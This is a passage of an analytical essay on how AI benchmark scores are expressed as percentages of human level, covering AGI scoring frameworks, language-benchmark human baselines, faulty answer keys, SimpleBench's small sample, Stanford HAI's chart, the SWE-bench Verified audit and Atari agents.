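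Hendrycks and colleagues accept part of this argument. They gave reasoning the same 10 points as every other ability because, although reasoning puzzles are good predictors of people's performance on other mental tasks, they say this need not be true of AI. But if the relationships between abilities may not carry over to AI, neither may the grouping into ten abilities, which determines what gets 10 points. Storing long-term memories and retrieving them count as two abilities, while all of mathematics counts as one. Merging these two memory abilities and weighting the resulting nine equally would raise GPT-5's total from 57% to 61%.

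One argument for the approach is that humans are the only available example of general intelligence, and psychologists have spent decades designing tests that isolate one ability at a time. A list of abilities drawn from that research is less likely to leave out something basic than a collection of existing benchmarks. The finding that GPT-5 couldn't remember a story, for example, doesn't depend on knowing how AI abilities vary together. There is also some evidence that AI abilities rise together. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two 2024 studies, by Ilić and Gignac and by Ren and colleagues, which found that many AI capabilities are closely related to the computing power used in training.

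That evidence is compatible with a general factor for AI, but it doesn't show that the ten human groups exist in AI systems. To find out, researchers would have to give the whole battery to many models and check whether the tests correlate in the same groups, and as strongly, as they do in people. Two profiles are far too few, and even results from a hundred models would be hard to interpret, because many models share training data or were built from one another.

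The objection is strongest when someone interprets 57% as an amount of intelligence. The score depends much less on the theory if we read it as a checklist of things that educated people can do. On that reading, GPT-5 earned 57 of 100 points, and the ten headings are a convenient way to organise them.

### Thompson's reply: 95% against 57%

Thompson replied on 16 October 2025. He compared the new GPT-4 score of 27% with his own figure of 48%. He contrasted the new GPT-5 score of 57% with 88% for o3, which he considered comparable to GPT-5's reasoning mode, and with 95% for progress overall. He agreed that current models have a jagged profile, but thought the definition hid how far they had come.

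He first objects to the target, arguing that AGI has always meant the ability of the median human and that demanding mastery changes the standard after the fact. The 90th percentile on pattern puzzles is indeed well above the median, but his own stricter definition is harder to meet than anything in the new framework.

Thompson's second objection is that CHC theory is controversial. It is, and Hendrycks and colleagues refer readers to its critics. Thompson adds that their co-author Kevin McGrew, a leading proponent of the theory, has called *g* "a statistical artifact". That would be a serious problem if the score depended on *g*, but it adds up scores for ten separate abilities, so McGrew's doubt is mainly a reason to pay more attention to the ten individual scores than to the total.

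Thompson also says the paper is biased because a long-time AI critic from New York University, presumably Gary Marcus, co-wrote it. People grade the tasks by hand, so their views could affect the marks. Someone with other views could check this by grading GPT-5 on the same tasks, but Thompson doesn't name any task on which GPT-5 deserved more points.

His remaining objection, that intelligence requires a body, can't explain why his figure is higher. If physical skill were an eleventh ability with the same weight, and GPT-5 scored zero because it has no body, its total would fall from 57% to 52%.

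Part of the gap arises because Thompson's count measures the field's progress toward AGI, so research can earn points. He awards 20 points for early theory and the Transformer, which came before any of the models in this comparison. Under the framework of Hendrycks and colleagues, a system gets points only for tasks it can do.

The two also require different amounts of the same ability. Thompson's checklist requires a working memory of about seven items, and he marks it as passed from GPT-4 onwards. Hendrycks and colleagues also test memory for voices, images, places and whole films, so they gave 2 points out of 10 to GPT-4 and 4 to GPT-5. Storing new long-term memories is worth 10 points in their score, but Thompson's checklist has no row for it. He does count progress on it elsewhere, though he gave Google's Nested Learning only one point.

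Another difference is that Hendrycks and colleagues graded GPT-5 alone, while Thompson's count combines the achievements of many systems. That count rose from 88% at the time of o3 to 95% in October 2025. Six of those seven points were for robots and one was for a research paper written by AI, so none reflected an improvement in GPT-5. The 88% also includes points for earlier robots, so it isn't a score for o3 alone.

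The definitions also lead to different verdicts on the same result. In 2025 both sides considered hallucinations unsolved. GPT-5 scored 0 out of 4 for avoiding them, and Thompson marked truthfulness as failed on his checklist. In October 2026 he changed it to passed because of Gemini 4 Argon. On a knowledge test by the company Artificial Analysis, Argon answered half the questions correctly and made up answers to 15% of the rest instead of admitting that it didn't know. Thompson compared this with studies in which people tell one or two lies a day, and concluded that Argon meets the standard of the median human. The comparison is loose, because lying is different from inventing an answer one believes. Hendrycks and colleagues require a rate below 5%. Argon made up answers to about 7.5% of all the questions, so it would miss that mark on this test, though its rate on SimpleQA could be different.

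## Language and knowledge tests: which people set the human baseline

Several older language benchmarks have human scores, unlike the ten-ability test on which GPT-5 scored 57%, and AI models have passed those human scores one after another since 2019. The scores come from very different groups of people. Some were crowdworkers, who do small online jobs for pay, and others were candidates with top marks in professional exams. One recent baseline comes from only nine people.

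### GLUE and SuperGLUE

GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation) is a set of nine language tasks that Alex Wang and colleagues released in 2018. In one task, a system decides whether a sentence is acceptable English, and in another, whether the second of two sentences follows from the first. The overall score is the average of the task scores.

Nikita Nangia and Samuel Bowman measured human performance a year later, in *Human vs. Muppet* (2019). They had crowdworkers learn each task from brief instructions and 20 examples. Five workers then answered each test question, and the majority answer counted. The average human score was 87.1, which Nangia and Bowman called a conservative estimate. The best model scored 83.9 in May 2019, but by early July a new model, XLNet, had reached 88.4.

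"Above human" on GLUE meant above people who had seen 20 examples of each task. The models had trained on far more, up to hundreds of thousands for some tasks. Nangia and Bowman also trained BERT, a leading Google model at the time, on small amounts of data, and concluded that learning the tasks from so little data was still a challenge for models. People with more practice might have scored higher than the human baseline of 87.1.

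The majority vote, on the other hand, raises the human score. If five workers each answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly and make their mistakes independently, their majority answer will be right 94% of the time. The gain is smaller in practice because real annotators often get the same questions wrong. Still, 87.1 is the score of five workers' combined answers, and a typical worker probably scored lower.

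SuperGLUE, a harder set of eight tasks, followed in 2019. It took some of its human scores from earlier papers and got the rest from crowdworkers, who again went through a short training phase. The human average was 89.8, nearly 20 points above the models it tested. In January 2021 Microsoft's DeBERTa scored 90.3, half a point above the human average.

### Two human levels on MMLU

MMLU has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, from chemistry to philosophy, with four options each. When Hendrycks and colleagues introduced it in 2020, they gave two human baselines. Crowdworkers without special training answered 34.5% of the questions correctly, less than ten percentage points better than guessing. The expert baseline was 89.8%, but no group of experts took the test to produce that figure.

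The human baseline is an estimate based on the exams from which many of the questions came. The researchers looked for the 95th-percentile score on each exam, which was around 87% for the US medical licensing exam, and made an educated guess where they couldn't find one. The baseline therefore reflects different top candidates in each subject, and a single person who was that good at law, medicine, physics and philosophy would be extraordinary.

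The choice between these two levels matters far more than anything a new model is likely to change. This table uses the human-normalised score, with guessing at 25%:

| Model | MMLU score | Compared with crowdworkers | Compared with estimated experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 43.9% | 199% | 29% |
| Gemini Ultra (December 2023) | 90.04% | 685% | 100.4% |

Google announced Gemini Ultra as the first model to outperform human experts on MMLU. The lead was 0.24 points, or about 34 questions out of 14,000. If we treat the questions as a sample of all possible questions on these subjects, the model's score has a margin of error of about half a point either way from chance alone. The human score is even less certain, because it is an educated guess that could easily be off by more than a quarter of a point.

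The lead also depended on how Google ran the test. Google got 90.04% by having the model work through each question 32 times and taking the most common answer if enough of the attempts agreed. With the more usual method of showing five solved examples and taking one answer, Gemini Ultra scored 83.7%, six points below the expert estimate. GPT-4 scored 87.29% with Google's method and 86.4% with the usual one, so the method also determined which company's model was ahead.

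According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, leading models now meet or exceed the human baseline on both SuperGLUE and MMLU. Both tests are saturated, so their scores no longer distinguish the best models.

### Average people, experts and groups

Crowdworkers and top exam candidates are two of the possible reference groups. Suppose nine people take a test of 100 questions and score 40, 45, 48, 50, 52, 55, 64, 90 and 96, while a model scores 57 on the same test. The two highest-scoring people are specialists in the subject. For 98 of the questions, at least one of the nine people gives the right answer.

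| Who counts as "human" | Human score | Model as a percentage | Where a similar standard appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median person | 52 | 110% | Thompson's first definition of AGI |
| Average of all nine | 60 | 95% | SimpleBench |
| Average of the specialists | 93 | 61% | MMLU's expert estimate |
| Best person | 96 | 59% | Thompson's stricter definition of AGI |
| Pooled group | 98 | 58% | GLUE, which pooled answers by majority vote |

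The model outscores six of the nine people but is still below the mean, because the two specialists raise the mean. Alan Thompson's phrase "average (median) human" equates the mean with the median, which is harmless when scores are spread evenly around the middle but misleading for a test like this one, where a few people know the subject and most don't.

An employer who wants to know whether a model can replace a specialist's advice needs the specialists' score, while the median is more relevant to a claim about ordinary people. The best person's score suits a claim that no human can match the model. A pooled score is the most demanding standard because no member of the group has to be good at everything, but it can be fair if the model also combines several attempts, as Gemini Ultra did.

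### Pay, instructions and disagreement

*What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Tedeschi, Bos and colleagues, 2023) examined claims that language models had outperformed people at natural language understanding (NLU). It argued that benchmarks such as SuperGLUE can't support these claims, partly because people and models took the tests under different conditions. Models answered the full set of questions, while people often answered only a small sample. Annotators' pay varied between datasets, and some papers didn't report it. Papers also often left out details of the annotators and their instructions.

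Most of these differences can lower the human score. Someone who earns a few cents per answer has good reason to work quickly, and someone with vague instructions may apply a sensible rule that differs from the one behind the answer key. A model trained on thousands of examples from the same dataset avoids the second problem because it can learn from them which rule the annotators followed.

Tedeschi and colleagues also looked at agreement between annotators. If two careful people agree on only 80% of a test's questions, many of them are probably ambiguous. A model that matches the answer key 90% of the time on such a test has probably learned which reading the annotators tended to prefer. That takes some skill, but it isn't evidence that the model understands language better than people do.

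Their remaining concern was that some of the answers in the key are simply wrong.

### What wrong answer keys do to the scores

If 5% of the answers in a key are wrong, a person who answers every question correctly scores 95%. A model that scores 97% on the same test appears to be at 102% of human level, but it must have given the wrong answer to at least 2% of the questions. Contamination is one way this can happen, since a model trained on the key may repeat the key's mistakes.

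*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) lists three reasons a question may be invalid: its wording is ambiguous, its answer key is wrong, or the grading is faulty (for example, it rejects a correct answer). Faulty grading takes the most work to find, because a reviewer has to read the models' answers as well as the question.

Checking thousands of questions by hand takes too long, so the researchers use the pattern of right and wrong answers to decide which questions to check. They start from the common practice of summarising a model's performance as its mean score. If that score really captures everything about the model's ability, then the chance that a model with ability θ answers a question of difficulty z correctly is

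P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − z)))

This is the Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing, which implies that a stronger AI model has a better chance on *every* question. If the strong models mostly fail a question and the weak ones mostly pass it, something is probably wrong with the question. But the method assumes that the benchmark measures only one skill, so it could also be a good question about a different skill. The researchers therefore send suspicious questions to human experts instead of deleting them automatically.

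They tested the method on GSM8K, the set of arithmetic word problems, where an earlier team had labelled 88 of 997 questions (8.8%) as invalid. The same paper's introduction, however, puts the share at about 5%. When most models get nearly everything right, a few dozen bad questions can determine their ranking. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 was third from the bottom before revision and second from the top afterwards.

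Invalid questions can also make a pass mark unreasonable. A system that solved every valid problem but missed all 88 invalid ones would score 91%, below the 95% pass mark in *A Definition of AGI*. In practice it would probably match the key on some of the ambiguous questions, but passing would still depend partly on agreeing with a faulty key.

Stanford HAI gives a much higher error rate for GSM8K, citing Truong and colleagues for invalid-question rates between 2% on the mathematics part of MMLU and 42% on GSM8K. The chart behind these figures is labelled "Precision@50", which Truong and colleagues define as the share of invalid questions among the 50 most suspicious ones, so the figures don't apply to whole benchmarks. The figures may also be counts rather than percentages, because a share of 50 questions is always an even number of percent, and the chart includes 9%, 23% and 31%. If so,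 the GSM8K figure means 42 out of 50, or 84%, which is the best precision that Truong and colleagues report.

In *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2025), Gema and colleagues estimated that 6.49% of MMLU questions contain an error. Here the errors may have made models look *worse* compared with people. The expert estimate of 89.8% comes mostly from results on the original exams, so mistakes introduced when researchers compiled the benchmark would lower the models' scores but not the experts'. If every faulty question were marked wrong, an expert who got 89.8% on the exams would get about 84% on MMLU. GPT-4 had already passed that score in March 2023, nine months before Google's announcement.

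### SimpleBench: nine people at 83.7%

SimpleBench is the set of trick questions on which Thompson last saw ordinary people beat the best models. It also covers everyday situations that require a sense of space, time or social behaviour. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*, it has 213 questions with six options each, and a model's score is its average over five runs.

In November 2025 the best model on the SimpleBench leaderboard was Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which scored 76.4%, compared with 83.7% for the nine people. In June 2026 Claude Fable took the lead with 81.9%, as Doroshenko reported in a newsletter on AI rankings. Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026) describes a leaderboard snapshot from 8 September in which two models scored above the human baseline: Claude Fable 5.1 at 86.6% and GPT-6 Astra Pro at 86.5%. The standard GPT-6 Astra was just below it at 83.6%.

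Tabbit, a browser company, marks its figures as unverified because it couldn't recheck the original source. Thompson gives the same 86.6%, but the introduction on SimpleBench's site doesn't confirm it. In mid-November 2026, the introduction still named Claude Fable as the top model, under the subtitle "Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models". It is probably out of date, as it was a year earlier, when it compared people with OpenAI's o1-preview at 41.7% although the leaderboard on the same page already had a model at 76.4%. So 86.6% is plausible, but it comes from secondhand reports.

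The human figure, 83.7%, is also less precise than its decimal place suggests. According to Tabbit, the nine people were native English speakers with at least high-school mathematics, and each answered 25 random questions. That makes 225 answers for 213 questions, or about one per question. No whole number of correct answers out of 225 gives 83.7% (188 gives 83.6% and 189 gives 84.0%), so perhaps not everyone answered exactly 25.

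SimpleBench's page gives only the average, so calculating its uncertainty requires an assumption about how much the nine scores varied. For a small group, the usual 95% margin of error is

margin = t × s / √n

where s is the standard deviation of the individual scores, n is the number of people, and t is a constant that depends on n. For nine people, t is 2.31. Luck with the questions sets a rough minimum for s. Even if all nine were equally able, with a true success rate of 83.7%, scores on 25 questions would typically have a standard deviation of about 7.4 points. Real people also differ in ability, so 10 points is a reasonable assumption.

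| Assumed standard deviation | Margin of error | Range for the human average |
|---|---|---|
| 7.4 points (luck only) | ±5.7 | 78% to 89% |
| 10 points | ±7.7 | 76% to 91% |
| 15 points | ±11.5 | 72% to 95% |

Claude Fable 5.1's lead of 2.9 points is well within the margin of error in every row. With a standard deviation of 10 points and a one-in-six chance of guessing correctly, its human-normalised score could be anywhere from 94% to 118%. Narrowing the margin to 2.9 points would require testing about 50 people, and narrowing it to one point would require nearly 400.

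The model's score also has a margin of error, of up to about 4.6 points if the 213 questions represent all questions of this kind. Running the model five times doesn't reduce this margin much, because it gets the same questions each time. The best single estimate puts the model slightly ahead of people, but nine people are too few to be sure.

These calculations account only for chance, and the choice of participants could matter more. The nine were native speakers who had completed a certain amount of schooling, so they don't represent the median adult worldwide. In 2024 the benchmark's creator, Philip, claimed on an earlier version of its site, *Simple Bench*, that English speakers, including "smart highschoolers", could score more than 90%. With a baseline of 90%, Claude Fable 5.1 would be at 95% of human level.

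### What a human baseline should report

SimpleBench's human sample was small, but its size was reported. In *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 human baselines and concluded that current methods are neither rigorous nor well documented enough to compare people and AI reliably. They also published a checklist for designing and reporting better baselines.

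*STREAM (ChemBio)*, the reporting standard for chemistry and biology tests, draws on their work. It warns that small samples are a common problem and recommends calculating in advance how many people a comparison needs. For partial credit, a company's report must state the number of participants, their qualifications and scores, how much time they had, and which resources they could use. For full credit, it must also state how the company recruited and motivated them, how long they spent on a typical question, and how uncertain the human score is.

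That uncertainty can be large even with a careful design. In one of the standard's examples, an imaginary panel of 15 experts earns $200 an hour plus bonuses for high scores. Their average is 62%, with a 95% range from 51.7% to 72.3%. A model could score ten points above that average without clearly outperforming the panel.

Under the standard, companies that publish no human baseline have to explain why and offer another comparison. Acceptable reasons are cost, legal limits, safety risks, and earlier models having already scored far above experts. The standard covers only the quality of reporting, so a company can meet it with a poor baseline as long as readers can see the baseline's flaws.

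Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google compared its model only with other Gemini models. When the researchers added expert scores from other sources, Gemini 2.5 Pro outscored the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three.

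One of those six comparisons used two versions of the same test. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers solving problems in laboratory work, the experts had to identify every correct option, while Gemini had to pick only one. Reed and colleagues point out the mismatch. In OpenAI's results, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on the one-answer version, but only 44% and 35% respectively when they had to identify every correct option. Expert scores from the harder version are therefore easier for a model to beat if it takes the one-answer version.

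## Stanford's chart of AI performance as a percentage of the human baseline

*Technical Performance* (2026), a chapter of Stanford HAI's annual AI Index, charts eleven benchmarks on one scale, with the human baseline at 100%. For each benchmark and year, the chart shows the best model's score as a percentage of the human score, so 105% means the model scored 5% higher than people. It gives no overall total. However, the best model can differ from line to line, so the chart as a whole combines results from several systems, as Thompson's countdown does.

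| Position in early 2026, according to Stanford HAI | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| At or above the human baseline | ImageNet (recognising what a photo shows), SuperGLUE, MMLU |
| "Reached or approached" it | GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science), MMMU (college-level questions with diagrams and tables), AIME (a school mathematics competition) |
| Below it | SWE-bench Verified (fixing software), OSWorld (using a computer) |
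| Not mentioned in the discussion of the chart | VQA (questions about pictures), SQuAD 2.0 (reading comprehension), MATH (competition problems) |

The second row has three benchmarks. On GPQA Diamond, the best model clearly exceeds the human baseline, scoring 93% to experts' 81.2%. On MMMU, the best model scored 88.2%, just below the best human expert's 88.6%. Yet the summary of Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) lists the kind of reasoning MMMU tests among the areas where models "meet or exceed" human baselines. These could both be right if the chart uses a lower human score for MMMU, such as an average expert's, but Stanford HAI doesn't specify which score it uses. The chapter gives no model or human score for AIME.

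### Accuracy and errors give different pictures

OSWorld tests AI agents, systems that carry out several steps on their own, on 369 tasks in a real operating system, such as organising files or moving information between applications. The best agent, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, completed 66.3% of the tasks, and computer science students completed about 72%. That puts the agent at 92% of human level, although it failed about a third of the tasks.

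The percentage is high partly because the students also failed more than a quarter of the tasks. It doesn't show whether the agent and the students failed the same tasks. Two agents could score 66.3%, but one that fails only where people struggle is much easier to work with than one that sometimes fails to rename a file.

A model can even score above 100% of the human baseline while getting many answers wrong. On LongBench v2, which tests understanding of long documents, experts with a 15-minute limit scored 53.7% and the best model scored 57.7%. The model therefore reached 107% of the human baseline while getting 42% of its answers wrong.

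If a model scores 95% and people score 90%, the model's accuracy is 5.6% higher, but it makes half as many errors. Comparing success rates and comparing error rates give the most different results when people rarely fail. At 92% of human level on OSWorld, the agent fails 1.2 times as often as the students. If people succeeded at 99% of the tasks, an agent at 92% of their level would fail about nine times as often.

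The table applies both calculations to seven benchmarks for which the chapter gives a human score. Only three of them are on the chart.

| Benchmark | On the chart? | Best model | People | Model's accuracy as a share of people's | Model's errors for each human error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Yes | 93.0% | 81.2% | 115% | 0.4 |
| LongBench v2 | No | 57.7% | 53.7% | 107% | 0.9 |
| MMMU | Yes | 88.2% | 88.6% | 99.5% | 1.0 |
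| OSWorld | Yes | 66.3% | 72% | 92% | 1.2 |
| Video-MMMU (learning from educational videos) | No | 66.0% | 74.4% | 89% | 1.3 |
| GAIA (questions for a general assistant) | No | 74.5% | 92% | 81% | 3.2 |
| ClockBench (reading analog clocks) | No | 50.1% | 90.1% | 56% | 5.0 |

Video-MMMU and GAIA are eight points apart in the accuracy column, but the gap in errors is more than twice as large on GAIA. For someone deciding whether to let an agent work unsupervised, the error column is usually more informative, because each failure wastes time or money. But the error ratio becomes unstable when people make almost no errors. If the human error rate is 1% instead of 2%, the ratio doubles while the model's score stays the same.

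Stanford HAI doesn't mention correcting for guessing, and without a correction, weak models look better than they are on multiple-choice tests such as MMLU. The highest possible value also varies by test, from 111% on MMLU to 139% on OSWorld, so a line may stop rising at 110% because models have reached the test's limit, even if AI progress hasn't slowed.

### SWE-bench Verified: "close to 100%" of an unknown baseline

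SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from open-source Python software. The model receives a description of a problem and the existing code, and has to write a fix that passes tests it can't see. According to Stanford HAI, performance rose from about 60% in 2024 to "close to 100%" in 2025.

The raw scores are much lower. Later, the same chapter gives a best result of 76.8%, for Claude Opus 4.5 in February 2026. Its timeline of new models lists 77.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, perhaps because the test setup was different. The highest figure, 80.9%, comes from OpenAI's audit of the benchmark, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

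"Close to 100%" is probably a share of the human score, like the other values on the chart. The full report's summary has the wording "near 100% of meeting the human baseline". But the chapter gives no human baseline for SWE-bench Verified, and Stanford HAI's technical appendix gives none for any benchmark, so readers can't check the calculation.

If "close to 100%" means at least 95%, a raw score of 76.8% implies a human baseline between 77% and 81%, and a raw score of 80.9% implies one between 81% and 85%. The source of such a baseline is unclear. The human score is arguably 100%, because programmers have already fixed every one of these problems and their fixes pass the tests. The best models would then be at 77% to 81% of human level. That comparison would put the models at a disadvantage, since the original programmers submitted the tests together with their fixes, and a programmer who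 saw only the description would probably fail some of them.

The reference to people then disappeared as the claim spread. The web page for Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report* (2026) says that performance "rose from 60% to near 100% in a single year". The same sentence appears in OODA Loop's *The 2026 AI Index Report*, a trade-press item. *Stanford AI Index 2026*, a blog post by the software company Arahi AI, describes coding benchmarks as reaching "near-perfect scores". The best model, at 76.8%, fails 116 of the 500 problems, but readers of these versions would reasonably conclude that it fails almost none.

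### What OpenAI's audit found

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having software engineers review 1,699 problems from an older benchmark and keeping 500. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended that other developers do the same.

The audit covered 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems. The most common flaw, in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that accepted only one way of writing the fix. For example, one test required a function called "get_annotation", a name that doesn't appear in the problem description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description didn't ask for. For example, one description covered a single bug, but the tests also covered two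 others.

The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that models often failed. But it corresponds to 82 problems, so at least 16% of the 500 are flawed. A programmer who solved every problem except those 82 would score about 84%. A human baseline in the low eighties would therefore be plausible even for very good programmers.

A model that solves the flawed problems may have seen the answers before. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, its written reasoning included a detail from the software's release notes that wasn't in the problem description. To look for more contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every problem in the benchmark. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. Google's Gemini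 3 Flash reproduced the fix for one problem, including the line numbers, when given only the problem's ID number.

Faulty tests lower a model's score and contamination raises it. OpenAI gives no corrected score, so the true success rate could be higher or lower than 80.9%. Contamination makes a percentage of human level too high, because memorised answers help only the models. The effect of faulty tests on that percentage is harder to predict, because they can lower the scores of both people and models.

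OpenAI competes with the companies whose models it tested, but it reported the same problem in its own models. Epoch AI, a research institute that runs its own tests of AI models, labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*. OpenAI recommended replacing the benchmark with a newer one, SWE-Bench Pro. The best scores on SWE-Bench Pro's public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI has since audited that benchmark too, according to its *Separating signal from noise*.

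### An olympiad gold medal and an analog clock

The chart can include only tasks that have a consistent scoring method and a human baseline. Stanford HAI acknowledges that these are tasks "that can be structurally evaluated" and that they may not cover everything AI needs for real-world use. Robots, for example, succeed in only 12% of household tasks, but the chart has no line for robotics. Homes and robots vary so much that it is hard to give every system the same test.

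The chart also leaves out some tasks it could include. It has two lines for competition mathematics but none for reading clocks, although the chapter's best-known contrast is between the two. Google's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 points at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal, within the four-and-a-half-hour time limit. On ClockBench, the best model read analog clocks correctly 50.1% of the time, compared with 90.1% for people. (The chapter also gives these figures as 50.6% and 90.7%.) ClockBench could be on the chart because it has a human baseline and its 720 questions, about 180 clock designs, have clear right answers.

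The contrast also exists within a single model. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 83.9% on MMMU, which is 95% of the best expert's score, but it read only 8.9% of the clocks correctly, about a tenth of the human rate. Counting right answers understates the gap between models and people on clocks, because the models' mistakes were also larger, typically one to three hours compared with three minutes for people.

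ClockBench isn't a neutral choice either. Researchers often build benchmarks around tasks that models do badly, since a test that models already pass is of little use for tracking progress. A chart of such tests would make AI look weaker than it is across everyday tasks. So neither the eleven benchmarks on the chart nor the ones left out are a representative sample of what people can do.

The percentage also depends on which of a benchmark's measures a chart uses. On Video-MMMU, the best model's overall score is 89% of the human score. The benchmark also measures how much a test-taker improves after watching a video. Human experts gained 33.1 points, and the best model on that measure gained 15.6, or 47% as much. The 47% figure is closer to what most people mean by learning from a video.

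### Separate lines and a single average

If someone averaged the chart's lines, the result would depend on which benchmarks the chart included. Of the seven benchmarks in the table above, the three on the chart average 102% of human level, which would suggest that AI has overtaken people. The other four average 83%, and all seven average 91%. The 83% is probably too low, because the Video-MMMU results don't include GPT-5 or Gemini 3, and the best GAIA score dates from September 2025. Still, most of the difference between 102% and 91% comes from the choice of benchmarks.

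With a separate line for each benchmark, adding ClockBench would put a new line at 56% and leave the others unchanged. A reader who distrusts the SWE-bench Verified line can ignore it without recalculating a total. Separate lines also show where progress is fast. On OSWorld, agents went from about 12% to 66.3%, or from 17% to 92% of the students' level. That gain would raise an average of OSWorld and ten other benchmarks by only about seven points.

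Comparing the heights of the lines can still mislead, because 100% is the performance of top exam candidates on MMLU, crowdworkers on SuperGLUE and computer science students on OSWorld.

Stanford HAI assumes that the model scores companies report are accurate, although the same chapter describes cases in which independent testers got lower scores. It also warns that the scores date from early 2026 and that newer models may have scored higher. If the chart gave the raw scores and the source of the human baseline for each line, readers could update it themselves and check whether "close to 100%" on SWE-bench Verified was ever correct.

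## Atari games: how averages hid the games that systems could not play

Researchers have scored AI systems as percentages of human level on Atari games since 2015, longer than on any other large set of tasks. In 2013 Bellemare and colleagues released the Arcade Learning Environment, software that lets a program play games for the Atari 2600, an early home console. Most later papers use the same 57 games. The systems, called agents, use reinforcement learning, which means they try actions and repeat the ones that raise the score. In 2020 an agent passed the usual human score on all 57, so the suite is now mostly of historical interest as a test of human level.

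### A tester with two hours of practice

DeepMind's DQN (deep Q-network) learned 49 of the games in 2015 from only the screen image and the score. For the human baseline, a professional games tester practised each game for about two hours, then played it around 20 times, for up to five minutes each time, without sound. The tester's average score set the 100% mark, and a program that chose random actions ten times a second, about as fast as a person can press the fire button, set the 0% mark. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* explains that DQN's result is its position between those two marks.

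The researchers trained a separate DQN network for each of the 49 games, using the same design and the equivalent of 38 days of practice each time. *Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) reports DQN scores of 1,707% on Boxing, 1,327% on Breakout and 7% on Asteroids.

These percentages depend heavily on the human score. *Human-Level Control without Server-Grade Hardware* (2021) reprints results for the game Name This Game, in which the tester scored 4,076 and DQN scored 7,257. That puts DQN at 278% of human level. DeepMind later used a human score of 8,049 for the same game, which would put DQN at 86%.

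In the basketball game Double Dunk, percentages of human level can be extreme because the human player did only slightly better than random play. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015), random play lost by 16 points on average and the human player by 14.4, so only 1.6 points separate 0% from 100%. DQN lost by 21.6 points, which is −350% of human level, while a tuned successor almost drew and got 981%.

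### MuZero at 5,662%, with six games below human level

*Agent57* (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) reports the scores of several agents on all 57 games. They include the paper's own agent, Agent57, and MuZero, a 2019 DeepMind agent that plans ahead with a learned model of the game.

| Summary of the 57 scores | MuZero | Agent57 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5,662% | 4,766% |
| Median | 2,382% | 1,933% |
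| Mean, with each game limited to 0–100% | 90% | 100% |
| Games above the human score | 51 | 57 |
| Worst game | −101% (Skiing) | 101% (Skiing) |

MuZero has the higher mean and median, but it fails badly on several games. It scores 22% on Private Eye, 3% on Pitfall!, and roughly zero on Venture and Montezuma's Revenge. On Solaris and Skiing, it does worse than random play.

The mean hides the games a system could not play because many of the other games let a good player keep collecting points. MuZero scored more than 25,000% on each of four games (Time Pilot, Assault, Beam Rider and Krull), and those four account for a third of the sum of its scores across all 57 games. It scored above its mean on only 19 of them.

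MuZero's median score across the 57 games is its score on Seaquest, which ranks 29th. The median would be the same however low the 28 scores below it were.

Even the count of 51 games may be too high. MuZero scored exactly 0 in Tennis, where random play loses by 23.8 points and the human player by 8.3, so a score of 0 is 154% of human level. An agent can score 0 by never serving. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) describes agents that learned to do this, and MuZero may have done the same.

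### Agent57 and the hardest games

Badia and colleagues designed Agent57 for the games that earlier agents couldn't learn. In some, such as Montezuma's Revenge, a player may need hundreds of actions to earn the first points, so an agent that acts at random has nothing to learn from. In Skiing, the penalty for missing a gate comes only at the end of the run, long after the mistake.

To encourage exploration, Agent57 adds a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations:

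total reward = game points + β × novelty

The agent plays only for points when β is zero and explores more as β rises. Agent57 learns 32 ways of playing at once, each with its own β and discount factor γ, which determines how much future rewards count. A reward n steps away counts for γⁿ of its value. A reward 1,000 steps away therefore keeps 90% of its value at γ = 0.9999 but almost none at γ = 0.99.

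A controller then favours whichever of the 32 is earning the most points on the current game. On Skiing it soon settled on a high γ. Using a value that high on every game made training very unstable, so γ had to vary by game.

Agent57 passed the human score on 51 games within 5 billion frames, or 2.6 years of continuous play at 60 frames a second. Skiing took 78 billion frames, or 41 years. People learn the game in far less time. DQN's human tester had practised for about two hours per game. The comparison is a little unfair to the agent, because people already know that ladders are for climbing and skulls mean danger, and Toromanoff and colleagues point out that Atari's designers relied on such knowledge.

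Later agents learned much faster. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) compares Agent57 with a newer agent called MEME. On Alien, where the human score is 7,128, Agent57 scored only 3,094 after 1 billion frames. MEME scored 41,049 after 200 million frames, which is about 39 days of play.

Agent57 narrowly beat the human player on Skiing, scoring −4,203 against −4,337. Its lead was 134 points, but its score had a spread of ±608 across six training runs. Badia and colleagues report the best average reached at any point in training, which favours the agent. The published result is that Agent57 beat the human score on all 57 games, but another set of runs could easily give 56.

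### World records as the 100% mark

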